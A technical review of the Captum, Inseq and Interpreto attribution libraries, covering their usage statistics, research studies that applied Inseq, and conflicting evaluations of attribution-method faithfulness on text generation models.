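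To reproduce Interpreto's default saliency in Inseq, a user must select input times gradient as the method, the logit as the attributed function, and the same rules for merging embedding dimensions and word pieces. Inseq asks researchers who cite it to name the exact release they used. Reporting the attributed function, baseline, unit and aggregation rule is just as necessary for a published heatmap, because a reader who knows only the method's name may be unable to recover even how the words rank by importance.

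## What researchers have used the libraries for

Captum is downloaded far more often than Inseq or Interpreto, but its download figures don't show how many people use it on generated text. Captum, which Kokhlikyan and colleagues introduced, had 228,803 downloads in one month, in or before June 2025, according to code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*, part of a French government index of open-source software. By December 2025, it had 59,740 a week, or about 260,000 a month. Inseq had 293 in a month around August 2025, and Interpreto had about 1,200 in a month in mid-2026.

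These are counts of downloads, not people. Some organisations run mirrors, which automatically copy every package from PyPI, the archive that most Python users install from. PyPI Stats warns developers to expect many more downloads from mirrors on the day they release a new version. Automated tests can also download a package each time they run.

Mirrors and automated jobs probably inflate the download figure for Interpreto, the library by Poché and colleagues. An ordinary install fetches the newest stable version. When downloads were counted in June 2026, that had been version 0.4.20 since 20 March, yet it accounted for only 20.6% of downloads over the latest quarter. Some projects deliberately stay on an older version, but mirrors and automated jobs seem a likelier explanation for most of the rest. So although Interpreto had four times as many monthly downloads as Inseq, this is weak evidence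 that more people use it.

The counts also miss some users. People can install Captum through conda, a separate package system, where Anaconda reports 147,500 total downloads by June 2026. A laboratory may also install a library once and use it for years.

The larger problem with Captum's counts is that the library works on any PyTorch model, including image classifiers, so they can include work unrelated to sequence generation. Code.gouv.fr lists two French public-sector projects that depend on Captum, and one of them, torch-fastText, classifies text. Inseq also installs Captum, so a new Inseq user can add to the counts for both libraries.

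### Stars, bug reports and citations

Captum had 5,416 GitHub stars and 125 code contributors in September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *github.com/pytorch/captum*. Inseq had 432 stars at about the same time. By May 2026 it had 466 stars and 13 contributors, according to Beam's *inseq-team/inseq*. Stars are bookmarks, and people can star a library without ever installing it.

Bug reports and questions are better evidence of use because the people who post them have usually tried the software. By August 2025, 38 people had opened 94 issues in Inseq's repository, 13 of them in the previous year. Sarti, who maintains Inseq, had opened 28 of the 94. He had also submitted 92 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), while 12 other people had submitted one or two each. Inseq therefore has a small group of active users and depends heavily on Sarti.

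In February 2026, one index showed no citations for the two-month-old Interpreto paper by Poché and colleagues, so there is little citation evidence yet of how researchers use the library. Even for older libraries, a citation doesn't necessarily mean that anyone used the software. The Interpreto paper cites Inseq, ferret and SHAP, but only to compare their features with Interpreto's.

### The publications listed by Inseq

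Sarti and colleagues keep a list of publications that used Inseq. A copy from June 2026 has 20 entries: six from 2023, ten from 2024 and four from 2025.

The list is incomplete. It had nine entries in February 2024 and 15 in a later version marked August 2024. It has since gained five more, including all four of its 2025 papers, but is still dated August 2024. The developers ask researchers to add their own papers, so the list omits any study that no one has submitted. Even the 2024 paper in which Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues described Inseq's newer features is missing.

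Sorted by their main subject, the entries look like this:

| Subject | Entries | Known to share an author with Inseq |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 4 | 2 |
| Dialogue | 3 | 0 |
| Factual knowledge and retrieved documents | 2 | 1 |
| New methods and tools, including Inseq | 4 | 2 |
| Negation, named entities and inclusive writing | 3 | 0 |
| Software, education, agents and chemistry | 4 | 0 |

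At least five of the 20 papers are by people who helped write the Inseq paper, so at most 15 are by outsiders. Some of these 15 are less independent than others. They include Zhao and Shan's paper on ReAGent, a method that is now part of the library. Two of the three dialogue studies come from the same research group.

Translation accounts for three of the six entries from 2023, one of the ten from 2024 and none from 2025. The higher share in 2023 fits the library's origins in translation. The newer entries include a tool for inclusive writing in Italian, a study of student success and a model that predicts the products of chemical reactions.

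### Pronouns that translation models overlooked

One of the independent studies used attribution to decide how to fix a model. Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023), in *A Tale of Pronouns*, tested gender bias in Flan-T5 and mT0, two models trained to follow written instructions. The models translated English sentences into German and Spanish. (Attanasio also led the work on ferret.)

The sentences came from WinoMT, a set of 3,888 sentences that each refer to people by occupation. A typical one is "The developer argued with the designer because her idea cannot be implemented." The word "her" refers to the designer, so a Spanish translation should use the feminine "diseñadora". Each sentence has a correct gender for the translation, unlike the Turkish sentences that Sarti and colleagues studied.

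The translation models tended to use masculine forms, even for occupations stereotypically associated with women. The team then used attribution to measure how much the English pronoun influenced the translated occupation. In translations with the wrong gender, the pronoun consistently had little influence.

The low scores for "her" suggest that the model barely used the one word that settles the designer's gender. The errors alone could not have shown this, because a model might give "her" a good deal of weight and still choose "diseñador" if other evidence for the masculine was stronger. The problem would then be the strength of the stereotype.

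Based on this result, the team added a few solved translations to the prompt, which made the models' translations significantly fairer. The diagnosis was therefore useful, but the improvement does not prove it correct, since examples with the right gender might also help a model whose problem was a strong stereotype. A more direct test would be to replace "her" with "his" and see whether the translated occupation changes. If it rarely does in the sentences the model gets wrong, the low scores are probably right.

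### Translating letter by letter

In *Are Character-level Translations Worth the Wait?*, Edman, Sarti and colleagues (2023) used attribution to describe how a model works. They compared two encoder-decoder models from Google: mT5, which reads and writes pieces of words, and ByT5, which reads and writes bytes (mostly single letters in English). They trained both for translation, with several languages and different amounts of data.

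ByT5 translated better, particularly when there was little training data. Much of its advantage came from rare words and from words with similar spellings in the two languages. This makes sense because a model that works with letters can copy most of a name and adjust the ending. ByT5 is slower, however. The Dutch phrase "verliest zijn baan" was three tokens for M2M-100 in the earlier example, but a byte model has to generate 18, counting the spaces, so attributing the phrase with saliency would take 18 backward passes instead of three.

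Sarti and Bisazza, two of Inseq's authors, were on this team. For each generated token, the team compared the influence of the source sentence with that of the translation so far. In terms of the attribution matrix, they looked at what share of each column fell in the upper block:

source share = scores of source tokens / (scores of source tokens + scores of generated tokens)

In ByT5, this share followed word boundaries. The source mattered more at the start of a word, and the letters already written mattered more as the word went on. To write "baan", for example, the model needs the source word "job" to choose the "b", but after "baa" there are few plausible ways to continue. The team took such patterns as a sign that the model can switch between handling whole words and individual letters, although its input is only bytes.

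Finding this pattern required attribution, because a translation quality score could not have revealed it. But any model that spells well should show the same pattern, since the last letters of a word are easy to predict from the first ones. The pattern therefore doesn't show that ByT5 translates better because it switches between words and letters. The source's share of influence is also relative, so it can fall when the generated letters become more influential, even if the source's influence stays the same.

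### Citations from inside the model

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) applies attribution to question-answering systems that retrieve documents and give them to a language model along with the question. The goal is to show users which document supports each statement in the answer. The model can be asked to write its own citations, but models often get the format wrong or cite documents that don't exist. Even a correct-looking citation may not match what the model relied on.

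The MIRAGE method runs PECoRe on the finished answer, with the retrieved documents as the context. It then cites the documents that contain the highest-scoring tokens.

Suppose a model answers "The bridge opened in 1932", and only the second document mentions that year. The probability of "1932" might be 0.90 with the documents and 0.05 without them, while "The bridge opened in" is about equally likely either way. MIRAGE would then select "1932", trace it to the same year in the second document and cite that document. Selecting tokens first also saves computation. If only eight tokens in a 100-token answer depend on the documents, the method needs gradients for eight tokens instead of 100.

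The team tested MIRAGE on two sets of questions. The first had short answers in several languages, and people had already judged which documents supported them. MIRAGE's citations agreed closely with these judgements. The second had open-ended questions, which Llama 2 and Zephyr answered at length. MIRAGE's citations for these answers were about as good as the ones the models wrote when asked to cite their sources.

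Both tests mainly measure whether a cited document supports the answer, but MIRAGE is meant to find the documents the model used, which are not always the same ones. If two documents give the same date and the model used only one, a judge may expect both citations, and a faithful method would lose points for citing one. If the date came from the model's training, a faithful method might cite nothing, even with a good source in the prompt. That would be useful to a researcher but would frustrate a reader who wants to check the date.

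Users of MIRAGE can get fewer citations by setting a stricter threshold. When a model writes its own citations, users can only change its instructions, which it may not follow. But MIRAGE needs gradients, so it can't run on a commercial model that returns only text.

### Hallucinations in code reviews, and agents that overfit

In 2025, Liu and colleagues used attribution scores as data for an automatic detector of hallucinations, meaning here descriptions that the code did not support. *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* examined two tasks that programmers often give to language models: summarising a change to a program and commenting on it as a reviewer. About 20% of the summaries and 50% of the review comments contained hallucinations.

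The team tried many measures for detecting these errors automatically. Most of the commonly used ones worked poorly alone, but combining several worked much better. Measures of the model's confidence and measures based on attribution both helped. It seems reasonable that attribution would help, since a comment that depends little on the input code is more likely to be invented.

The team could check the detector against texts that people had labelled, so no one had to judge whether a heatmap made sense. This avoids the risk of people trusting a convincing but unfaithful explanation. However, success at this task doesn't prove that the scores are faithful. A score could be a useful warning sign simply because it tends to be unusual when the model is writing about something unfamiliar.

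Aissi and colleagues (2025) used attribution to help diagnose prompt overfitting in language models that act as agents in simple worlds described in text. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for reaching its goal. The trained models did worse when a prompt described the same kind of situation in a format other than the one used in training.

The researchers found this result without attribution, by changing the prompt and measuring the effect. They used attribution, together with the model's internal representations, to investigate the cause. The attribution scores show whether an agent responds to the parts of the prompt that describe its goal and surroundings or to features of the format. The team then added a training objective that encourages the model to represent different descriptions of the same situation similarly, which made the agents more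 robust to new wording. As with the pronouns, the success of the remedy is encouraging, but changing the prompt directly gives stronger evidence of the problem than the heatmaps do.

### Users in 2026

Research with Inseq has continued since the last entry on its list. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes ELIA, a tool for people who find these analyses hard to read. It uses Inseq to run saliency, Integrated Gradients or occlusion on a generated text, and displays the attribution matrix as an interactive heatmap. A second language model then receives an image of the heatmap and a short summary of its most important numbers, and uses them to write an explanation in plain language.

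Inseq's developers had warned against showing attributions to the users of a product. A written explanation may make a heatmap easier to understand, but it can also make a wrong heatmap more persuasive. ELIA's developers checked the faithfulness of the written explanations, but the text could match a heatmap that misrepresents the model, so a user would need to test both the text and the heatmap.

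ELIA also searches Dolma, the training data of the open model OLMo, for documents similar to the text under study. The developers call this influence tracing, but similarity is not evidence of influence, because a model might have learned a fact from a very different document or from thousands of them.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a new attribution method and uses Inseq to run the established methods for comparison. In May 2026, Inseq did not support the OLMo models, so the figures comparing the methods omit them, although the new method could handle them. ReAGent also did not work with Llama on the team's system. ELIA uses OLMo's training data, which suggests that its developers found a way around the lack of OLMo support. Still, relying on one library can limit which methods and models a comparison includes.

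Interpreto's best-documented use is in aviation. Mussot, Hoofd and colleagues (2026) published a case study on explaining language models that process NOTAMs, the notices that warn pilots of hazards such as a closed runway. Poché and colleagues cite the study as evidence that their library is accessible and useful in industry. Three of the study's four authors also wrote the Interpreto paper, including François Hoofd of Thales Avionics, so the study is a demonstration by the library's own developers.

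Other companies helped build Interpreto. IRT Saint Exupéry, the French research institute that led the project, names Ampère, Renault, Thales and Scienta Lab as industrial partners. Their involvement shows that they want tools of this kind, and the library probably suits some of their needs. Stronger evidence of adoption would be a company outside the project using Interpreto to find a fault in its own model.

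## Studies that compare attribution methods on generation models

Several groups have tested which attribution method is most faithful for text generators, and their rankings conflict. In 2024, ReAGent ranked well ahead of attention weights and gradient-based methods. In 2026, a shortened version did worse than random scores on one measure, while attention weights did well. The tests themselves help explain the conflict.

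### Deleting the important words first

The simplest test deletes tokens in order of their scores and watches the probability of the output fall. If a method has found the tokens the model relied on, the fall should come early. For a prompt x with n scored tokens and an output y, the deletion score is

D = (1/n) · Σ over k from 1 to n of [p(y | x) − p(y | x without its k highest-scoring tokens)]

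This is ferret's comprehensiveness with steps of one token. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at a probability of 0.80. Method 1 ranks the words "France", "capital", "The", and method 2 ranks them in reverse. (Neither scores "of" or "is".)

| Words deleted | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 2, if losing "The" confuses the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
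| 1 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Deletion score | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

The test works as intended in the first two columns. The last column shows how an unnatural input can distort it. If the model rarely saw text with a gap at the start, deleting "The" may ruin the prediction even though the word gives no information about France. Method 2 then scores nearly as well as method 1. An occlusion method that fills gaps with the same placeholder would also rank "The" highly, and the deletion test would wrongly support that ranking.

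Insertion does the reverse, starting from an empty prompt and adding the highest-scoring tokens first. Both tests use only the tokens' ranking by score, so scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 get the same result as 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, even though the first set attributes almost all of the output to one token.

### Removing a little of everything

To test the sizes of the scores as well, Zhao and Shan adapted two measures that Zhao had developed with Aletras for classifiers. Soft-NC corresponds to comprehensiveness and Soft-NS to sufficiency. Both measures set randomly chosen values in each token's embedding to zero instead of deleting whole tokens. A token with a score of 0.8 loses about 80% of its values under Soft-NC and keeps about 80% under Soft-NS.

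The measures also need a way to express how much the prediction changed. Zhao and Shan found that the probability of one particular token was too sensitive, since almost any damage sent it close to zero. They used the Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities of the whole vocabulary before (p) and after (p′):

H = (1/√2) · √[Σ (√p(v) − √p′(v))²], over all tokens v

H is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the two predictions have no token in common. The two measures are then

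Soft-NC = H(important parts removed) / H(everything removed)

Soft-NS = [H(everything removed) − H(important parts kept)] / H(everything removed), or 0 if this is negative

If blanking the whole prompt moves the prediction by 0.8 and removing the important parts moves it by 0.6, Soft-NC is 0.75. Higher is better for both.

### ReAGent's lead in 2024

Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven older methods on three GPT and three OPT models, which ranged from about 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. All six are old and small by today's standards. The prompts came from three datasets. Those in the first strongly implied the next word, those in TellMeWhy asked why a character in a short story did something, and those in WikiBio asked the model to continue a biography. For longer outputs, Zhao and Shan tested every fifth token.

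They report each result as the logarithm of its ratio to the result for random scores, so 0 means no better than random. These are the averages over the six models for four of the eight methods:

| | Soft-NC: next word | Soft-NC: stories | Soft-NC: biographies | Soft-NS: next word | Soft-NS: stories | Soft-NS: biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 5.40 | 4.50 | 1.98 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
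| Integrated Gradients | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| LIME | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.91 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.46 |
| Attention, all layers | −0.28 | 2.16 | 1.18 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.30 |

ReAGent has the best average in every column, but in the full results it came first in 23 of the 36 combinations of model, dataset and measure. For GPT-J, the largest of the GPT models, it came first in only one of six. On biographies, either LIME or Integrated Gradients scored better than ReAGent with all three GPT models.

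About 70% of the older methods' Soft-NS results were not significantly different from those of random scores. Either most of these methods fail to find the words that are enough for a prediction, or the measure was flawed.

Zhao and Shan ran Inseq's implementations of the gradient-based methods and LIME on both model families, but they had to write ReAGent and the two measures themselves.

### A planted cue gives a different order

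The next-word dataset allows a second test because its designers deliberately included the clue to the next word. A typical prompt mentions landing in Japan, adds a sentence about a nightmare involving a grandmother, and ends with "I was staying in the capital". The model should predict "Tokyo" because of "Japan". The nightmare sentence is a distractor, and the researchers kept only prompts where the model made the same prediction with and without the distractor.

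For the smallest GPT-2 model in the study, Zhao and Shan checked whether each method's highest-scoring words included the clue but not the distractor. A separate search for the shortest sufficient set of words determined how many words they took.

| Method | Included the clue | Avoided the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 100% | 59% |
| Integrated Gradients | 99% | 50% |
| Attention, all layers | 94% | 71% |
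| ReAGent | 93% | 71% |
| Attention, last layer | 90% | 75% |
| Input times gradient | 47% | 47% |
| Attention rollout | 36% | 93% |

Attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers, avoided the distractor mostly by selecting other irrelevant words. ReAGent and plain attention were practically tied, but on the soft measures, with the same model and dataset, ReAGent scored 2.09 and 4.01 while attention was no better than random.

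The planted cue is also an imperfect standard. An unchanged prediction doesn't prove that the distractor had no effect on the model, since it might have changed the probability of "Tokyo" without changing the top prediction. But if the model did rely on "Japan", attention identified the word almost every time, and its scores on the soft measures didn't reflect this.

### Keeping the same amount of text

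Huang and Chan (2026) offer an explanation for some of these results in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They point out that Soft-NS partly rewards a method for having large scores. A token with a high score usually remains after masking, so a method that gives every token a high score keeps most of the text, and the prediction changes less.

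They measured this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film reviews. Grad-ELLM is their own method, which combines gradients with the match between tokens that attention computes.

| Method | Tokens kept on average | Original Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
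| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every established method only because they kept four times as much of the review. The same flaw may well explain why so many methods looked no better than random in 2024. Zhao and Shan don't report how many tokens each method kept, so nobody can correct their figures from the published tables.

The remedy is to make every method keep the same share of the text, π. Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that

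(1/m) · Σ sᵢ^α = π, over the m tokens of the input

For example, one method gives four tokens the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Both rank the tokens in the same order, but the first keeps 1.11 tokens on average and the second keeps 1.70. With α = 0.5, the first set of scores becomes the second, so the two methods get the same result. The test repeats this for every π from 5% to 95% in steps of five points, averages 15 random maskings at each value, and reports the area under the curve. Here the masking blanks whole tokens instead of single numbers in their embeddings.

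Huang and Chan ran the corrected measures on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with five datasets. Three were classification tasks, which the models answered with a single word. The other two were TellMeWhy and WikiBio, the story and biography tasks from the ReAGent study. This table gives the averages for those two datasets, calculated from the published results.

| Method | Sufficiency: Llama | Sufficiency: Mistral | Comprehensiveness: Llama | Comprehensiveness: Mistral |
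|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Input times gradient | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Saliency | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| ReAGent | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Random scores | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

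Every method now beats random scores on sufficiency, the clearest change from 2024. But on comprehensiveness, four of the eight methods do worse than random scores with Mistral.

ReAGent drops from first place to last or nearly last, but this is weak evidence against it. Because it is slow, Huang and Chan limited it to 32 rounds and two runs, compared with three runs and an average of 108 to 364 rounds, depending on the model, in the original study. ReAGent starts from random scores, so stopping it early would leave them close to random, and its results were roughly at that level. Huang and Chan also left it out of their check of the original measures. The 2026 study therefore discredits the measure that ranked ReAGent first, but doesn't settle whether ReAGent was better than the other methods.

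Huang and Chan mainly claim that Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness across all five datasets, for example 0.919 with Llama against 0.887 for DeepLIFT. With Llama, this lead depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 and every method scored above 1.5. A value above 1 means that removing part of the prompt changed the prediction more than blanking all of it, which is a sign of unnatural inputs. On the other four datasets, value zeroing and attention average 0.57 and Grad-ELLM averages 0.55. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for Grad-ELLM that scored best on the same measures for each model and dataset, but did not tune the other methods this way.

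Huang and Chan used Inseq to run all the established methods, mostly with default settings. To save memory, they reduced Integrated Gradients to 16 steps, fewer than its inventors recommended. They report that on a film review with Llama, attention took 0.31 seconds, saliency 0.63, Integrated Gradients 6.45, ReAGent 17.5 and value zeroing 45.2. Value zeroing's running time is hard to justify for Llama, since its comprehensiveness in the table above is the same as attention's.

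### Translation: training a second model on the heatmaps

Zhao and Shan left encoder-decoder models, translation and summarisation for later work. For translation, researchers can compare the attribution scores of source tokens with human word alignments, but this measures only plausibility.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if an attribution matrix captures how a translation model works, it should help a second model imitate the first. They used Inseq to compute matrices for two existing models, Marian-MT and the larger mBART. They then trained a new model from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs, feeding each matrix into its attention. The new model also received a matrix for every test sentence.

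The table shows the results for German to English in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. The reference is a human translation in the first two columns and Marian-MT's own output in the last, which makes the last column closer to a test of faithfulness. The new model multiplied its attention scores by the matrix, which usually worked best of four ways of combining the two.

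| Attribution method | Marian-MT | mBART | Marian-MT's own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matrix | 25.8 | 26.1 | 54.6 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 | 59.7 |
| Input times gradient | 33.7 | 28.2 | 66.5 |
| Saliency | 33.8 | 28.4 | 66.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 28.4 | 66.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 | 67.3 |
| Input times gradient, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 32.2 | 70.0 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 | 74.2 |
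| Attention, all layers | 45.8 | 39.0 | 75.4 |

French and Arabic gave similar rankings. Random matrices and matrices with a simple diagonal both made translations worse than using no matrix, so the gains come from information in the scores.

It is unclear whether the BLEU scores measure faithfulness. Each attribution matrix is computed from the finished translation, even at test time, so it contains part of the answer. If a column peaks on "loses", the new model can use it to predict that the next word translates "loses". Any good word alignment would help in this way, even if it didn't reflect what the original model relied on. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and use the BLEU scores only to compare attribution methods.

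The test may also favour attention-like scores. The team trained another network to predict the matrices, and the methods whose three largest scores per word were easiest to predict were also the most helpful (correlation between 0.88 and 0.97). They take this as support for their view that a matrix helps if it resembles what a transformer can produce itself. If they are right, a faithful matrix could still be unhelpful because the new model can't use its pattern.

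The most troubling result is that the ranking of the methods depends on where the matrices enter the new model. The gains in the table come from feeding them into the encoder's self-attention, among the source words. Feeding them into cross-attention, between the translation and the source, mostly did harm, even though it seems the natural place for such a matrix. For French with multiplication, Integrated Gradients then gained 4.7 points and attention lost 7.2. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the new model sometimes departs from the expected translation, after which the fixed matrix no longer matches its words. Whatever the cause, such a ranking can't be a straightforward measure of how well the scores describe the original model.

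Inseq made it practical to get eight kinds of matrix from two models in the same format. The team wrote the code for the new model and its modified attention. They left out most perturbation-based methods because computing them for so many sentences would have taken too long, so the study doesn't show how well occlusion, LIME or ReAGent would work on translation.

The closest study for code is Liu and colleagues' on detecting hallucinations, but its finding is about attribution measures as a group, so it doesn't help anyone choose between methods.

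### Why the rankings disagree

Attention, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient appear in all three of the larger studies, so they allow a direct comparison.

| Test | Models | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-NC | GPT and OPT | Integrated Gradients, input times gradient, attention |
| Soft-NS | GPT and OPT | Integrated Gradients, attention, input times gradient |
| Corrected comprehensiveness, generation tasks | Llama-3.1-8B | Attention, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients |
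| Corrected comprehensiveness, generation tasks | Mistral-7B | Attention, Integrated Gradients, input times gradient |
| Corrected sufficiency, generation tasks | Llama-3.1-8B | Integrated Gradients, input times gradient, attention |
| Corrected sufficiency, generation tasks | Mistral-7B | Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, attention |
| Helping a second model, German to English | Marian-MT and mBART | Attention, Integrated Gradients, input times gradient |

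Five of the six possible rankings of the three methods appear in these studies. Some of the gaps between methods are tiny, and with 15 random maskings, a difference of 0.01 in the corrected measures may be due to chance. But chance can't explain all the variation in rankings. Several causes of this variation show up within a single study, where most other factors stay the same.

The ranking of attribution methods can depend on the metric, even when the model, texts and attribution scores are the same. With Mistral on biographies, saliency had the best corrected sufficiency (0.573) but the worst corrected comprehensiveness (0.481, below random scores). Value zeroing had the best comprehensiveness (0.765) and, apart from random scores, the worst sufficiency (0.456). A method can find a few words that preserve the prediction but miss others that also support it, so someone looking for every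 cause of a harmful answer needs a different method from someone looking for the shortest explanation.

A metric can also resemble the method it tests. Huang and Chan repeated their tests while holding the attention weights at their original values, as value zeroing does. With Llama, value zeroing then had the best average comprehensiveness across the five datasets, though it had done worse than random scores with ordinary attention.

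Huang and Chan also ran a deletion test on the classification tasks, recording how often the model's answer changed as they removed 5% of the tokens at a time. A higher rate is better.

| | Film reviews: Llama | Film reviews: Mistral | Yes-or-no questions: Llama | Yes-or-no questions: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.257 | 0.272 | 0.239 | 0.278 |
| Input times gradient | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.296 | 0.302 |

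With both models, attention is clearly better for the reviews and worse for the questions. A possible reason is that many words in a review suggest the same opinion, while a question about a passage may depend on one detail, but the study didn't test this.

A method's score can vary with the model it is applied to. In Zhao and Shan's results, LIME had an average Soft-NC of 3.47 for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and −1.43 for an OPT model of similar size, while Integrated Gradients fell from 3.44 to 0.33. Model size may also matter. In Huang and Chan's results, attention ranked sixth of eight methods on average corrected sufficiency for Llama-3.1-8B and first of seven for the 70-billion-parameter version. The gaps were small in both cases, however, and Huang and Chan ran the larger model in 4-bit form, which may have affected the rankings. Citing earlier work on retrieved documents, *Learning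 to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports that averaged attention is effective for some models and very inaccurate for others.

Two groups can both use Inseq and still test different versions of a method. "Attention" means the average of all layers in the translation study and the last layer in Huang and Chan's. Zhao and Shan tested both. The last layer was close to random on Soft-NC, at 0.05 to 0.09 depending on the task, while the average of all layers reached 2.16 on the story questions. The conflict is therefore greater than the table above shows, because the last layer did well with Llama and Mistral but had done worst with GPT and OPT. In the translation study, computing input times gradient at the last encoder layer instead of at the embeddings improved the result by about four BLEU points.

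In Huang and Chan's study, the attributed function was the probability of the chosen token for most methods, which used Inseq's default settings, and the token's logit for Grad-ELLM. The metric measures neither, because it uses the Hellinger distance over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.4, and removing a word moves all of Lyon's probability to "Nice". The word doesn't affect the probability of "Paris", so a faithful method should give it a score of zero. But the Hellinger distance is 0.63, so the metric penalizes the method for that correct score. None of the three studies changed only the attributed function, so the size of this effect is unknown.

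Nourbakhsh and colleagues tried two ways of merging the scores for a token's embedding dimensions, and the Euclidean length always gave better results than the average. Their test measured usefulness for translation, so it doesn't show which rule is more faithful. The choice of unit also matters for long answers. Walker and Ewetz score a pair of sentences by averaging the scores between each token in one and each token in the other. If one date in a ten-token source sentence has a score of 0.9 for the same date in a five-token answer, and the other 49 scores are zero, the source sentence scores 0.018, even though removing it could change the answer completely. Walker and Ewetz note that perturbation-based methods can avoid this averaging by altering sentences directly, so a sentence-level comparison may put gradient-based methods at more of a disadvantage than a token-level one.

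New methods tend to score best in the papers that introduce them. ReAGent and Grad-ELLM both did, and so did the method in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which had the highest overall faithfulness in masking tests with Llama-3.1-8B on facts, reading comprehension and film reviews. This can happen without bad faith, because developers know how to set up their own method and naturally choose a measure that captures what they were trying to improve. The translation study did not introduce an attribution method, which is a point in its favour despite its unusual test.

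Small samples add to the problem. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compared methods on six models with four measures of faithfulness, but used only seven prompts. The ranking of methods changed so much between film reviews and yes-or-no questions that another seven prompts could easily favour a different method.
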